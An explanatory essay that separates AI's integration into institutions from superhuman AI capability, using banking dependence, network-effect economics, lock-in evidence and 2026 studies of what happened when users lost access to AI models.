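# AI's integration into society and superhuman AI capability: telling the two apart and judging arguments that link them

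## What the two claims say

Artificial intelligence (AI) can change a society in two ways. People and institutions may build so much of their work around AI systems that they can no longer manage without them, as happened earlier with electricity and computers. Or the systems may become better than people at thinking, including research, planning, engineering and persuasion. Writers on the future of AI discuss both, often in the same paragraph and with the same words ("powerful", "transformative", "out of our control"). The two kinds of change require different evidence and, when something goes wrong, different remedies, so anyone judging an argument about AI's impact has to know which kind it depends on.

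Suppose a bank uses an AI system to screen payments for fraud. The system fails, and the bank can't release any payments until it is restored. A newspaper reports that the bank "cannot function without AI". One reader takes this to mean that the bank has let its clerks go, rebuilt its procedures around the system and kept no fallback. Another thinks it means that the system can do something no clerk could. The first reading is about how the bank is organized, and it could be true even if the software were simple. Losing its ledger database would also stop the bank, although the database isn't intelligent. The second reading is about the system's abilities, which would be the same if the bank had bought it and never switched it on.

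Real banks are moving towards this position. In IT Finanzmagazin's *Minimum Viable Bank* (2026), Armin Warda of the software company Red Hat writes that AI systems are becoming critical to banks because they increasingly monitor, steer or even carry out banking processes by themselves. He wants banks to have emergency plans and substitute systems that can keep a basic service going. Red Hat sells software, so his account warrants some caution, but the advice is sensible for any system a bank depends on, however capable that system is.

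### Capability, integration and dependence

Capability is what an AI system can do when someone gives it a task, whether or not anyone uses it. At the far end of the scale lies superhuman general intelligence: a single AI system that outperforms the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Chess programs have beaten the best players for decades without coming anywhere near this, because chess is all they do. (Whether a whole network of people and machines could count as a superhuman intelligence is a separate dispute.)

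The classic statement of the single-mind idea is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than any person. It could therefore design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

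Neither the definition nor the derivation mentions users. A machine in a locked basement that nobody consulted would qualify. Good also expected the explosion to transform society "in an unimaginable way". That is a further claim, because it requires people to adopt the machine's designs, say, or the machine to act on the world by itself. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, treat this step as a separate question. They take artificial general intelligence to mean AI that matches or surpasses human-level intelligence across a range of tasks, and argue that the dispute over whether it would transform society depends largely on people's views of history and technological change. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the matter. Without it, he thought, the world would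 get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

Integration is the extent to which people and institutions use an AI system, delegate decisions to it and arrange their work around it. It is close to what Vinge called absorption. Dependence is the loss they would suffer if someone withdrew the system. Integration and dependence tend to rise together, but one can change without the other because the loss depends on what the user can fall back on. Suppose the bank's system screens 100,000 payments a day. If the only fallback is clerks who can screen 5,000, withdrawing the system holds up 95,000 payments a day. If an older AI model can screen 90,000, withdrawal holds up 10,000. The bank's dependence is nearly ten times greater in the first case, even though the system is equally capable and screens every payment in both.

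Financial regulators already reason this way. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, looks at criticality, concentration and substitutability when it assesses the sector's reliance on AI. British law uses a test based almost entirely on dependence to designate "critical third parties", outside suppliers so important to finance that regulators oversee them directly. Under HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024), the Treasury may designate a supplier only if it thinks a failure of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how much essential activities rely on those services, and how many and what types of firms use them, but not how intelligent the services are. The first four designations, dated 13 July 2026 in the UK government's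 *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, went to subsidiaries of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, because banks and insurers run on their cloud services.

A month earlier, the United States had provided the opposite case, in which AI models kept their capabilities but customers lost access to them. On 12 June 2026 the government barred the AI company Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both for every customer. Customers' dependence on the models seems to have been low. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that Anthropic's less powerful models kept running. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models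 offline* (2026) adds that Fable had gone on wide release only that week, which left customers hardly any time to reorganize their work around it. The government lifted the controls after nearly three weeks. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, thinks they were hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. None of these accounts measures what customers lost, so their low dependence is an inference from the fallbacks they had.

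### Four ways the two could be related

An argument from one kind of impact to the other needs some relation between them, which is often unstated. There are four candidate relations.

Saying that a society depends on AI is different from saying that AI has surpassed human abilities. One clear case of either without the other is enough to show this, and the cases above include both. Fable was just as capable when it had no customers, and cloud storage is indispensable without being intelligent. Hardly anyone would say outright that the two claims are the same, but people still imply it through loose wording.

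Capability can cause integration, since people adopt what works, but the process may be slow. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", expect bottlenecks at every stage. According to Programmable Mutter's summary of their view in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, they point to air traffic control, which still relies in many places on mid-twentieth-century technology because organisations find it so hard to rebuild their processes. Causation can also run the other way. In his 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describes a flywheel in which the economic value of AI pays for ever more infrastructure to run increasingly powerful systems. Arguments that appeal to network effects, or to natural selection among AI systems, also make causal claims. All of these arguments need to include a mechanism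 and some idea of how fast it works.

Either integration or superhuman capability might be enough to cause the same outcome. A bank's payments can stop because a mediocre AI system it relies on has failed, or because criminals have broken in with a highly capable system the bank has never used. Giving up AI would protect the bank only from the first. The EU AI Act comes close to recognizing in law that either can be enough. The European Commission may designate a model as posing "systemic risk" if it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of models above the Act's general threshold. The criteria include the computation used in training, benchmark results and reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access. However, the Commission makes one overall assessment, and the Act's definition of systemic risk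 still ties the risk to "high-impact capabilities", so a weak model with a very large number of users might not be designated.

AI's capability and its integration into society might also be independent, in which case knowing how capable AI has become wouldn't help us estimate how far institutions rely on it. That is hard to believe across a whole economy, because firms seldom keep software that doesn't work, but it is quite plausible within a narrower range of capability. Once several systems are good enough to screen payments, a bank's choice among them may depend on price, contracts and habit, and further gains in capability may not change how the bank uses them.

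More than one of these relations can hold at once. For example, capability might cause integration and also be able to cause the same harm without integration.

### Three forms of conflation

Conflating integration and capability means treating them as one thing, or assuming that evidence or remedies for one also apply to the other.

"ChatGPT is more powerful than any human, because so many people rely on it" conflates two meanings of "powerful". It slightly compresses a real passage, in which Altman writes that ChatGPT has, "in some big sense", already overtaken every human being in history in power, and then mentions the hundreds of millions of people who rely on it every day. That reliance supports a claim about reach, but the comparison with a human being suggests a claim about minds. Altman hedges, and says separately that AI systems are "smarter than people in many ways", so a careful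 reader of the post can keep the two claims apart, but someone who reads only the headline can't. *Altman*, a report on the post by the German technology site heise, replied that ChatGPT had suffered widespread outages a few hours earlier and the world was still standing. That is a fair but weak test of dependence, since a few hours of outages show less than a month would, and it has no bearing on how intelligent ChatGPT is.

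Widespread use of AI in banks doesn't show that machines smarter than bankers are close, because adoption can also rise when prices fall or when a supplier bundles AI with software the banks already have. Nor do a model's exam results prove that banks can't do without it. Singh (2026), in *Bankers are asking the wrong questions about artificial intelligence*, argues that AI's capability limits effective adoption in banks less than bankers' failure to see that AI can be no better than the systems it helps to automate. If so, test scores could rise a lot with little change inside the banks. The number of people a model reaches can also mislead about how many depend on it. Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" within days of its release, when that figure could show how many people had access but very little about how many would miss it.

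"This model is dangerously good at hacking, so every bank should have a second AI supplier" conflates remedies. A second supplier protects the bank if the first one fails, but it doesn't make the model any less dangerous. Remedies for the two problems can also conflict. The British rules are meant to keep a supplier's service running through a disruption, whereas a government alarmed by what a model can do may want to switch it off. The June directive was a response to that kind of alarm. Officials had told Anthropic about a technique for bypassing the safeguards on the model's cybersecurity abilities, and the shutdown that followed affected every customer, whatever they used the model for. Officials were not necessarily confusing the two problems, since cutting off access does prevent misuse. But the damage a shutdown does depends on integration, and the same order might do far more damage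 to users who had spent five years building their work around the model.

### Questions to ask of any argument

In November 2026, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all suffered outages within a week. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials ruled out a coordinated cyberattack, which some people had feared, and that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the outages to botched software patches. AI models had been finding security flaws faster than technical staff could safely repair them. Bank of America alone had 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, also blamed real-time AI security patching. The summary "AI brought down the banks" fits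 either kind of impact.

*Which property does the harm or benefit come from?* The pressure on these banks came from a narrow AI capability, finding flaws in code. It didn't come from dependence in the strict sense, since nobody had withdrawn an AI system from them. Because the capability is narrow, the outages aren't evidence of superhuman general intelligence either.

The hold-one-fixed test checks whether a harm or benefit would remain if one property changed while the other stayed fixed. If the banks used AI just as they did, but models were no better than human reviewers at finding flaws, the flood of patches would stop and most of the reason to rush would go with it. A bank that used no AI at all would still have to patch in a hurry, because attackers could turn today's models on its software. The harm therefore depends on capability. In the case of the payment-screening bank, it depends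 on integration: a less capable program in the same role would also have stopped the payments when it failed, while a good fallback would have kept them moving with the AI system unchanged. The test can also reveal a cause that is neither property, such as slow testing. Jeff Collins, who runs the technology company WanAware, told Forlini that AI finds vulnerabilities at machine speed while testing and deployment safeguards "remain stuck at human speed". A bank with faster testing might have had no outage.

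Someone might argue from the November outages that AI will soon run the banks' computer systems. The missing step could be that people can't keep up with the patches, so banks will hand the approval of patches to AI as well. That causal link from capability to integration is believable, but the outages do not establish it. Establishing it would require evidence that banks are delegating these approvals and that the pressure to do so will last. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance hopes that the pressure won't last. On this view, the discovery of flaws should peak and then slow as companies repair the underlying problems in their software.

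## Finding out whether network effects are at work

Network effects feature in many arguments that society will be unable to give up AI. A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The idea comes from the economics of telephones and computers, and it could explain why institutions keep using an AI system even when its rivals are as clever or cleverer. But people also use the term loosely for other things that keep customers with a supplier, so it is worth checking whether there is a network effect.

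### Direct and indirect effects

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) sets out the standard distinction between direct and indirect network effects. Each new telephone subscriber benefits the others directly, by giving them one more person to call. Buyers of a personal computer benefit one another indirectly, because software companies write more programs for computers that sell well. AI could have effects of both kinds. If companies' AI agents could negotiate only with agents from the same supplier, every company that joined would make that supplier's system more useful to the others. If developers wrote most of their add-ons for the most popular assistant, its users would benefit indirectly.

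The size of the network depends on which products work together. Stereo record players all played the same records, so a brand's sales didn't affect what its owners could listen to. In Katz and Shapiro's model, firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society, while firms with small networks tend to want it.

Buyers' expectations matter too, because buyers have to choose a product before they know how large its network will be. A buyer in the model will pay up to r + v(yᵉ), where r is what the product is worth to that buyer without any other users, yᵉ is the network size the buyer expects, and v(yᵉ) is the extra value of a network that size. If buyers all expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will dominate.

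Accidents can also decide the outcome. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and people may drive on either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead, perhaps because of a stray dog or the timing of a traffic light, everyone else joins it. Arthur also models two technologies, A and B, that improve as more people adopt them. Half of the adopters prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. While the two are close, people choose the one they prefer, and the lead drifts back and forth. If A gets far enough ahead, its improvements outweigh the other group's preference for B, and everyone chooses A from then on. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concludes that an economy can get stuck this way with a technology that isn't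 necessarily efficient.

Strictly speaking, the 1983 model contains no network effect. Adopters keep the version available when they adopted, so early adopters gain nothing when others follow. The technologies improve with use, which can produce the same pattern of market shares as a network effect.

### How a weaker system can keep its users

Suppose that two AI systems compete, and that the benefit to each user is:

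quality + 10 × share of users

System A has a quality of 10 and system B only 7, but B came first and has 80% of the users. Each 10% of users adds 1 point of network benefit, so B gives each user 7 + 8 = 15 points and A gives 10 + 2 = 12. Someone who moves alone from B to A gains 3 points of quality but loses 6 points of network benefit, so nobody moves and the weaker system persists.

| Expected share of users on A | Benefit from A | Benefit from B |
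|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 17 |
| 20% | 12 | 15 |
| 35% | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 50% | 15 | 12 |
| 100% | 20 | 7 |

A and B are equally attractive when 10 + 10s = 7 + 10(1 − s), so the break-even value of s, A's share of users, is 0.35. If users expect A's share to pass 35%, each of them does better by choosing A, and the market can tip all the way to A. Otherwise they stay with B. They would all be better off if everyone used A, with 20 points each, than if everyone used B, with 17, but no one gains by switching first.

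A could also win on quality. At its present share it needs more than 13 points of quality, because 13 + 2 only equals B's 15. With more than 17, it would win even if every user expected to be alone on it. So a product can lock users in without superhuman ability, and a rival can break the lock-in if it is far enough ahead in a capability that users value.

If A and B were compatible, users of either would get the full 10 points of network benefit. A would then be worth 20 points and B 17, so B's users would gain by switching even though neither system's quality had changed. If retraining reduced the benefit of switching by 2 points for each of B's users, their break-even share would rise from 35% to 45%. These numbers are invented, and the straight-line network benefit is a simplification (Katz and Shapiro assume that each additional user adds less than the one before). Anyone who predicts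 lock-in to a real AI system needs some reason to think that the network benefit is large compared with the difference in quality.

### How often the worse product wins

The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that typists were stuck with it through historical accident, although the rival Dvorak layout was better. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, re-examined the typing experiments and the early competition between keyboards, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Three ergonomic studies they cite found Dvorak to be 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster. An experienced typist might sensibly refuse to retrain for a gain that small, even if nobody else cared which keyboard they used.

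Liebowitz and Margolis object to more than the keyboard example. *Network Externality* (1994) accepts that network effects are important but argues that the market failures economists attribute to them rest on fragile theory and have not been documented. Margolis points out that many indirect effects are ordinary price changes. If rising computer sales make chips cheaper, for example, computer buyers gain, but that does not mean the market has failed. An article in CFO, a magazine for finance executives, distinguishes weak lock-in, in which a customer would lose more than they gained by switching, from strong lock-in, in which customers would all gain by switching together but can't coordinate. System B's users in the example above would be in strong lock-in, but Liebowitz told the magazine that there is no known instance of it.

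Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, reply that new typists still learn QWERTY, even though they have nothing to unlearn. If they spend a fifth of their working time typing and QWERTY is 5% slower than Dvorak, they must value using the common keyboard at 1% of their earnings or more. This cleverly puts a lower bound on a network effect, but it depends on the disputed 5% and on learners having considered Dvorak at all. The mechanism is sound, but it is unclear how often it leaves people with something much worse, so we can't infer from QWERTY whether society would get stuck with a bad AI system.

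### Other reasons to stay with a system

Suppose a bank has used the same AI system to screen payments for five years and won't give it up. A network effect could be the reason if, say, banks on the system could send each other fraud alerts through it, but there are other possible explanations.

The bank may face switching costs. It has connected the system to its ledgers and written its procedures around it. If it changed suppliers, it would have to pay for that work again, even if it had been the supplier's only customer. Farrell and Klemperer explain that customers facing switching costs want their own purchases to be compatible over time, whereas network effects make them want compatibility with other users. A rival can overcome the bank's switching costs by offering it enough money, but to overcome a network effect it may have to convince the other banks as well.

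Feedback from user data can act like a network effect or add a switching cost. Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, distinguish learning across users from learning within one user's own data. If fraud attempts at other banks improve the screening at this one, the bank benefits when they use the same system, much as it would from a network effect. If the system learns only from this bank's payments, the bank faces another switching cost, because a new supplier would have to start from scratch. In their policy article *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright add that network effects from data are usually weaker than the standard kind and less likely to lock customers in. One reason may be that the bank can test how well a system screens payments today without guessing which system other banks will join.

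Economies of scale lower a supplier's cost per customer. Training a model costs the same however many banks use it, so a supplier with many customers can charge each of them less. If a rival matched the price, banks would no longer have this reason to stay.

Finally, the bank's clerks may have left or forgotten how to screen payments. Medicine offers some evidence that skills can fade. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centers that had introduced AI for colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Because the study was a before-and-after comparison, something else may explain part of the drop. Loss of skill makes a bank dependent on AI in general, but not on its current supplier.

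To check for a network effect, imagine that the other customers leave while the system's price and quality stay the same. If the bank loses nothing, there isn't one. More users can even make a product less valuable to each of them. Larson, in *5 More Mistakes About AI*, observes that a consultant who produces slides faster with AI has an edge only until other consultants do the same. They may all feel obliged to adopt it anyway, but the pressure comes from competition. (Whether competition also selects for systems that are hard to remove is a separate question.)

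### Horizon and CrowdStrike

One of the best-documented cases of harm from integrated software involved neither a network effect nor an intelligent machine. From 1999 the UK Post Office required the self-employed sub-postmasters who run most of its branches to keep their accounts on Horizon, a Fujitsu computer system. Bugs made Horizon report shortfalls that didn't exist, and the Post Office treated the figures as reliable and demanded the money. Between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters in cases that relied on Horizon data, about 700 of them in prosecutions brought by the Post Office itself. The High Court confirmed in 2019 that bugs had caused false shortfalls, and Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute in 2024. A public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

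Horizon, an accounting system, could do so much damage because the Post Office and the courts trusted its output over the word of the people using it. Either better software or independent checks of disputed figures would have prevented the harm. Sub-postmasters used Horizon because their contracts required it. The Post Office was still running it in 2025 after failed attempts to replace it, which points to switching costs.

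On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update to its Falcon software. The update made the program look for a 21st input value where there were only 20, which crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many computers by hand. Delta Air Lines alone canceled about 7,000 flights over five days, and the insurance company Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. Falcon uses machine learning to detect attacks, but the crashes came from a much simpler fault. They did this much damage because airlines, hospitals and banks ran Falcon on machines they couldn't work without, and the update reached those machines at almost the same time.

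### What AI services show

If strong network effects tied people to one AI supplier, the early leader should have pulled further ahead, but ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Google's Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, according to Apptopia data reported by Fortune (2026). According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Google also has the advantage of being able to put Gemini on Android phones. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* reports that 73% of the Android users in its survey used Gemini, compared with 49% of iPhone users, and attributes the gap mostly to default placement.

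Many people also use several providers, which weakens any network effect because joining one network no longer means giving up another. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets apps send requests to many models. Popular apps used a mix of models, and demand for new models settled within weeks of release. But OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, and Fradkin notes that its data don't cover people who use ChatGPT's own app. PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* offers some contrary evidence from consumers, concluding that most users start with one service and stop there. However, 83% of its respondents had used ChatGPT, 48% Gemini and 30% Microsoft's Copilot. These figures add up to 161%, so many respondents must have tried at least two.

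*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on paying consumers, drawn from the card transactions of 174 million Americans. The major AI providers kept only 20% to 45% of their paying customers from one year to the next, and switching rose around major model releases. This looks like the second half of the worked example, in which better quality overcomes whatever keeps users from leaving. Low retention doesn't always mean that subscribers have moved to a rival, though, because some may have gone back to a free version.

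Businesses seem to switch providers less. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that only 11% of enterprise teams changed provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a supplier they already had. It also reports that firms usually add suppliers and rarely replace them. That could reflect switching costs or satisfaction with current suppliers. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) predicts that firms will remain dependent on a single provider where a product relies on one model's particular features, and become less dependent where they install software that can route requests to any model.

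Stored memory is a plausible source of switching costs, because an assistant that has learned a user's habits and projects is tedious to replace. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that these costs can grow even as prices fall. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that AI agents will handle much of the switching, so the only remaining barriers would be data that users can't export and partners who refuse to move. There is little evidence on the size of either effect. It would help to know whether users with long histories leave less often than similar users without them.

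Shared protocols are the clearest case of a network effect in AI, but the effect doesn't favor any one supplier, because rivals can all adopt the same protocol. The Model Context Protocol, for example, is a common standard for connecting AI models to tools and data, and it becomes more useful to everyone who adopts it as more tools support it. This is the case in the worked example where A and B are compatible and the better system wins. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* warns that the benefit is incomplete, because login systems and the choice of models still differ between providers. Direct network effects could quickly become strong if suppliers allowed their agents to deal only with agents from the same supplier.

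Falling prices make it cheaper to try a rival. Taboga (2026) records in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that R1, a Chinese model, launched in January 2025 at $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, when OpenAI's o1-preview cost $60. Closed models from the four leading US laboratories fell from 64% of OpenRouter's traffic that month to 23% in July 2026, although their absolute usage grew nearly fortyfold. A startup called Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Prices for top models have fallen much less, and Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens in July 2026. Customers may pay that much because they get better results or because switching would be expensive, and traffic figures don't show which.

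All of this evidence concerns lock-in to a particular provider. Egan and colleagues found that consumers have much weaker preferences for individual providers than for AI overall, so people may switch freely between providers and still be unwilling to give up AI altogether.

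## Measuring capability and integration separately

Researchers measure an AI system's capability by setting it a task and comparing the result with what people can do. They measure integration by counting users, hours of use and the decisions that people leave to the system. To measure dependence, someone has to take the system away or estimate what would happen if they did. Market shares don't measure how much society depends on AI as a whole, and neither do test scores, since a model can excel at tasks that hardly anyone needs done.

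### Capability in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several checking programs accepted the proof.

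The proof is strong evidence of capability, and would be just as strong if nobody ever used the theorem. But Levent Alpöge guided the approach until, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof shows what Claude can do with an expert's help, but we don't know how far it would have got alone.

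*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, without human hints, on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics whose answers are easy to check but hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. One of them adapts a black-hole calculation from five dimensions to four, which took a physicist who worked on the original paper about a day. The best agent, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of under $3, and 46 when it couldn't search the web. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, until the experts found mistakes in their own solutions. Weaker models did much worse, with GLM 5.3 solving only 21 with web access.

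Chandra and colleagues conclude that some models may already surpass the best human researchers at concrete calculations, but they don't extend this to physics research as a whole. Research also requires building a theory and finding a good question before calculating anything. In their experience, agents that propose problems dwell on details people find uninteresting and are poor at changing direction when a problem proves too hard. That may be why no agent had yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on its own. Neither the proof nor the calculations establish superhuman general intelligence.

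### How far people and firms use AI

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Someone who asks one question a week counts as much in that figure as someone who works with the system all day. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) gives a better idea of how intensively people use AI. In the third quarter, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but fewer than a third of them (16% of all employees) said they used it daily.

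A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's higher figure is compatible with the overall Census figure, because a corner shop and a national bank count equally in a share of businesses, and because employees may use AI that their employer hasn't adopted. Neither figure shows how much work people delegate to AI. A bank whose clerks polish their emails with AI and a bank whose AI approves payments by itself would both count as users.

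Effects on profit and productivity are harder to find. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen 2.1% in a year, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years.

National productivity is a crude measure for this purpose. Suppose that the 16% of employees who use AI daily each get 10% more done, and that they otherwise produce as much as the average worker. Output per hour would then be 1.6% higher than without AI. If that gain had built up evenly over four years, it would have added about 0.4 percentage points a year, which other influences on productivity could easily hide. Growth of 2.1% is therefore compatible with AI being quite useful, but hard to reconcile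 with AI already doing most skilled work. Productivity figures also don't show who received the gain, so economists look at labor's share of income for that.

### What happened when users lost access

How often people use AI doesn't show how much they depend on it. A clerk who tidies up emails with AI every day might hardly miss it, while a bank that needs an AI system once a year to restore its ledgers after a failure might be in serious trouble without it.

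Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 provided a natural test. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied software developers on GitHub, a website where they submit changes to a project's code as "pull requests", which someone then merges into the project. Hua compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during the three days before the withdrawal with 8,908 who used an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, and never Fable. Comparing how the two groups changed over the same days removes the effects of anything that influenced both.

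While Fable was available, its users named it in 82% of their pull requests. During the suspension that fell below 1%, and about three-quarters named Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of coding ability, against Fable's 80.0%. Yet access to Fable raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect may have been zero. Only one of Hua's alternative calculations showed a statistically significant gain, of 3.6 points. The developers also submitted no less work during the suspension. After access returned, only 27% of their pull requests named Fable.

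Hua suspects that developers mostly give AI tasks that the older model could already do, which would make the extra capability real but largely unused. However, the merge rate is a poor gauge of quality. In 95% of a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the person who opened the request also merged it, so a merge usually shows only that this person considered the work finished. The rate also had little room to rise, because before Fable's release its future users were already getting about 93% of their pull requests merged within a week. The share merged within an hour started lower, but Hua found no change in it. Five other model upgrades in 2026 brought no detectable gain in the weekly merge rate.

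These developers never had to work without AI. They were like the bank that loses its best screening system but still has an older model that can handle 90% of the payments. Companies that had built Fable into their own software may have had more trouble. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised them to look for every internal tool that called the suspended models, including tools that adopted the latest model automatically. Before switching models, they might also have to repeat validation tests and check their commitments to customers. Hua's data on public pull requests would miss most of that work.

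Developers had fewer alternatives during an earlier withdrawal, when Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. Losing access reduced Italian developers' output by 6.4%, measured by the projects they created, the changes they made to code and the pull requests they opened. The use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. Bonabi and colleagues concluded that workarounds to the ban and switching to other models were unlikely to have affected the results much.

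The ChatGPT of 2023 was far less capable than either Fable or Opus 4.8, but losing it seems to have hurt developers more. The two studies use different measures, so the size of the difference means little, but its direction is what we would expect if dependence is determined largely by what developers can use instead. The length of a withdrawal also matters. Bonabi and colleagues note that Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared the four days before the Italian ban with the four days after it began, and found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output.

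The most direct evidence on dependence on AI in general comes from a very small study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It asked ten heavy users in South Korea to work for four days without any large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Participants put off tasks, accepted lower standards in their writing and underestimated how long work would take. One described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". A student said she wouldn't have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment due. But some participants got better help from colleagues than they usually got from AI, and several felt that the work was more their own.

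Oh and colleagues chose people who scored highly for dependence, so we can't infer from the results how common such difficulties are. Participants also knew they would have AI back within days. Losing it permanently could be worse, because they couldn't keep postponing the work, or it could become easier as they relearned old skills.

### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* offers one explanation of why impressive models have had modest economic effects. It distinguishes between developing methods, building applications and adopting those applications. A review in the law journal Jotwell illustrates the difference with legal research: creating a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion.

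In a later explanation, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor divide adoption further, into users learning what to do with a product and organizations changing around it. Applied to the bank that screens payments, their four stages would look like this:

| Stage | What happens at the bank | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | A model can recognize fraudulent payments | Accuracy on payments it hasn't seen before |
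| Applications | A supplier builds the model into screening software | Errors and breakdowns in live use |
| Early adoption | Clerks learn when to trust the software | Share of payments they leave to it |
| Adaptation | The bank changes its staffing and procedures, and regulators change their rules | Payments held up if the supplier withdraws the software |

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, rather than when a laboratory develops it, and that each stage has its own speed limit. Users change their habits slowly, and institutions may be slower still because many people have to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades, as it did for earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They also warn against confusing the number of users with the amount of use, citing a study from August 2024 in which 40% of US adults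 used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Those numbers are now old, but Gallup found the same kind of gap between occasional and daily users.

A product change can increase use of a capability that has existed for some time. According to the guide, hardly anyone was using OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, nearly a year after the first one came out. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the appropriate model automatically.

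Narayanan and Kapoor write that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of their view, since they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. They are right as far as diffusion goes, because the Riemann proof is no evidence that banks can rewrite their procedures faster. Evidence against their view would have to come from the later stages, such as large organizations regularly rebuilding their work around AI within a year or two.

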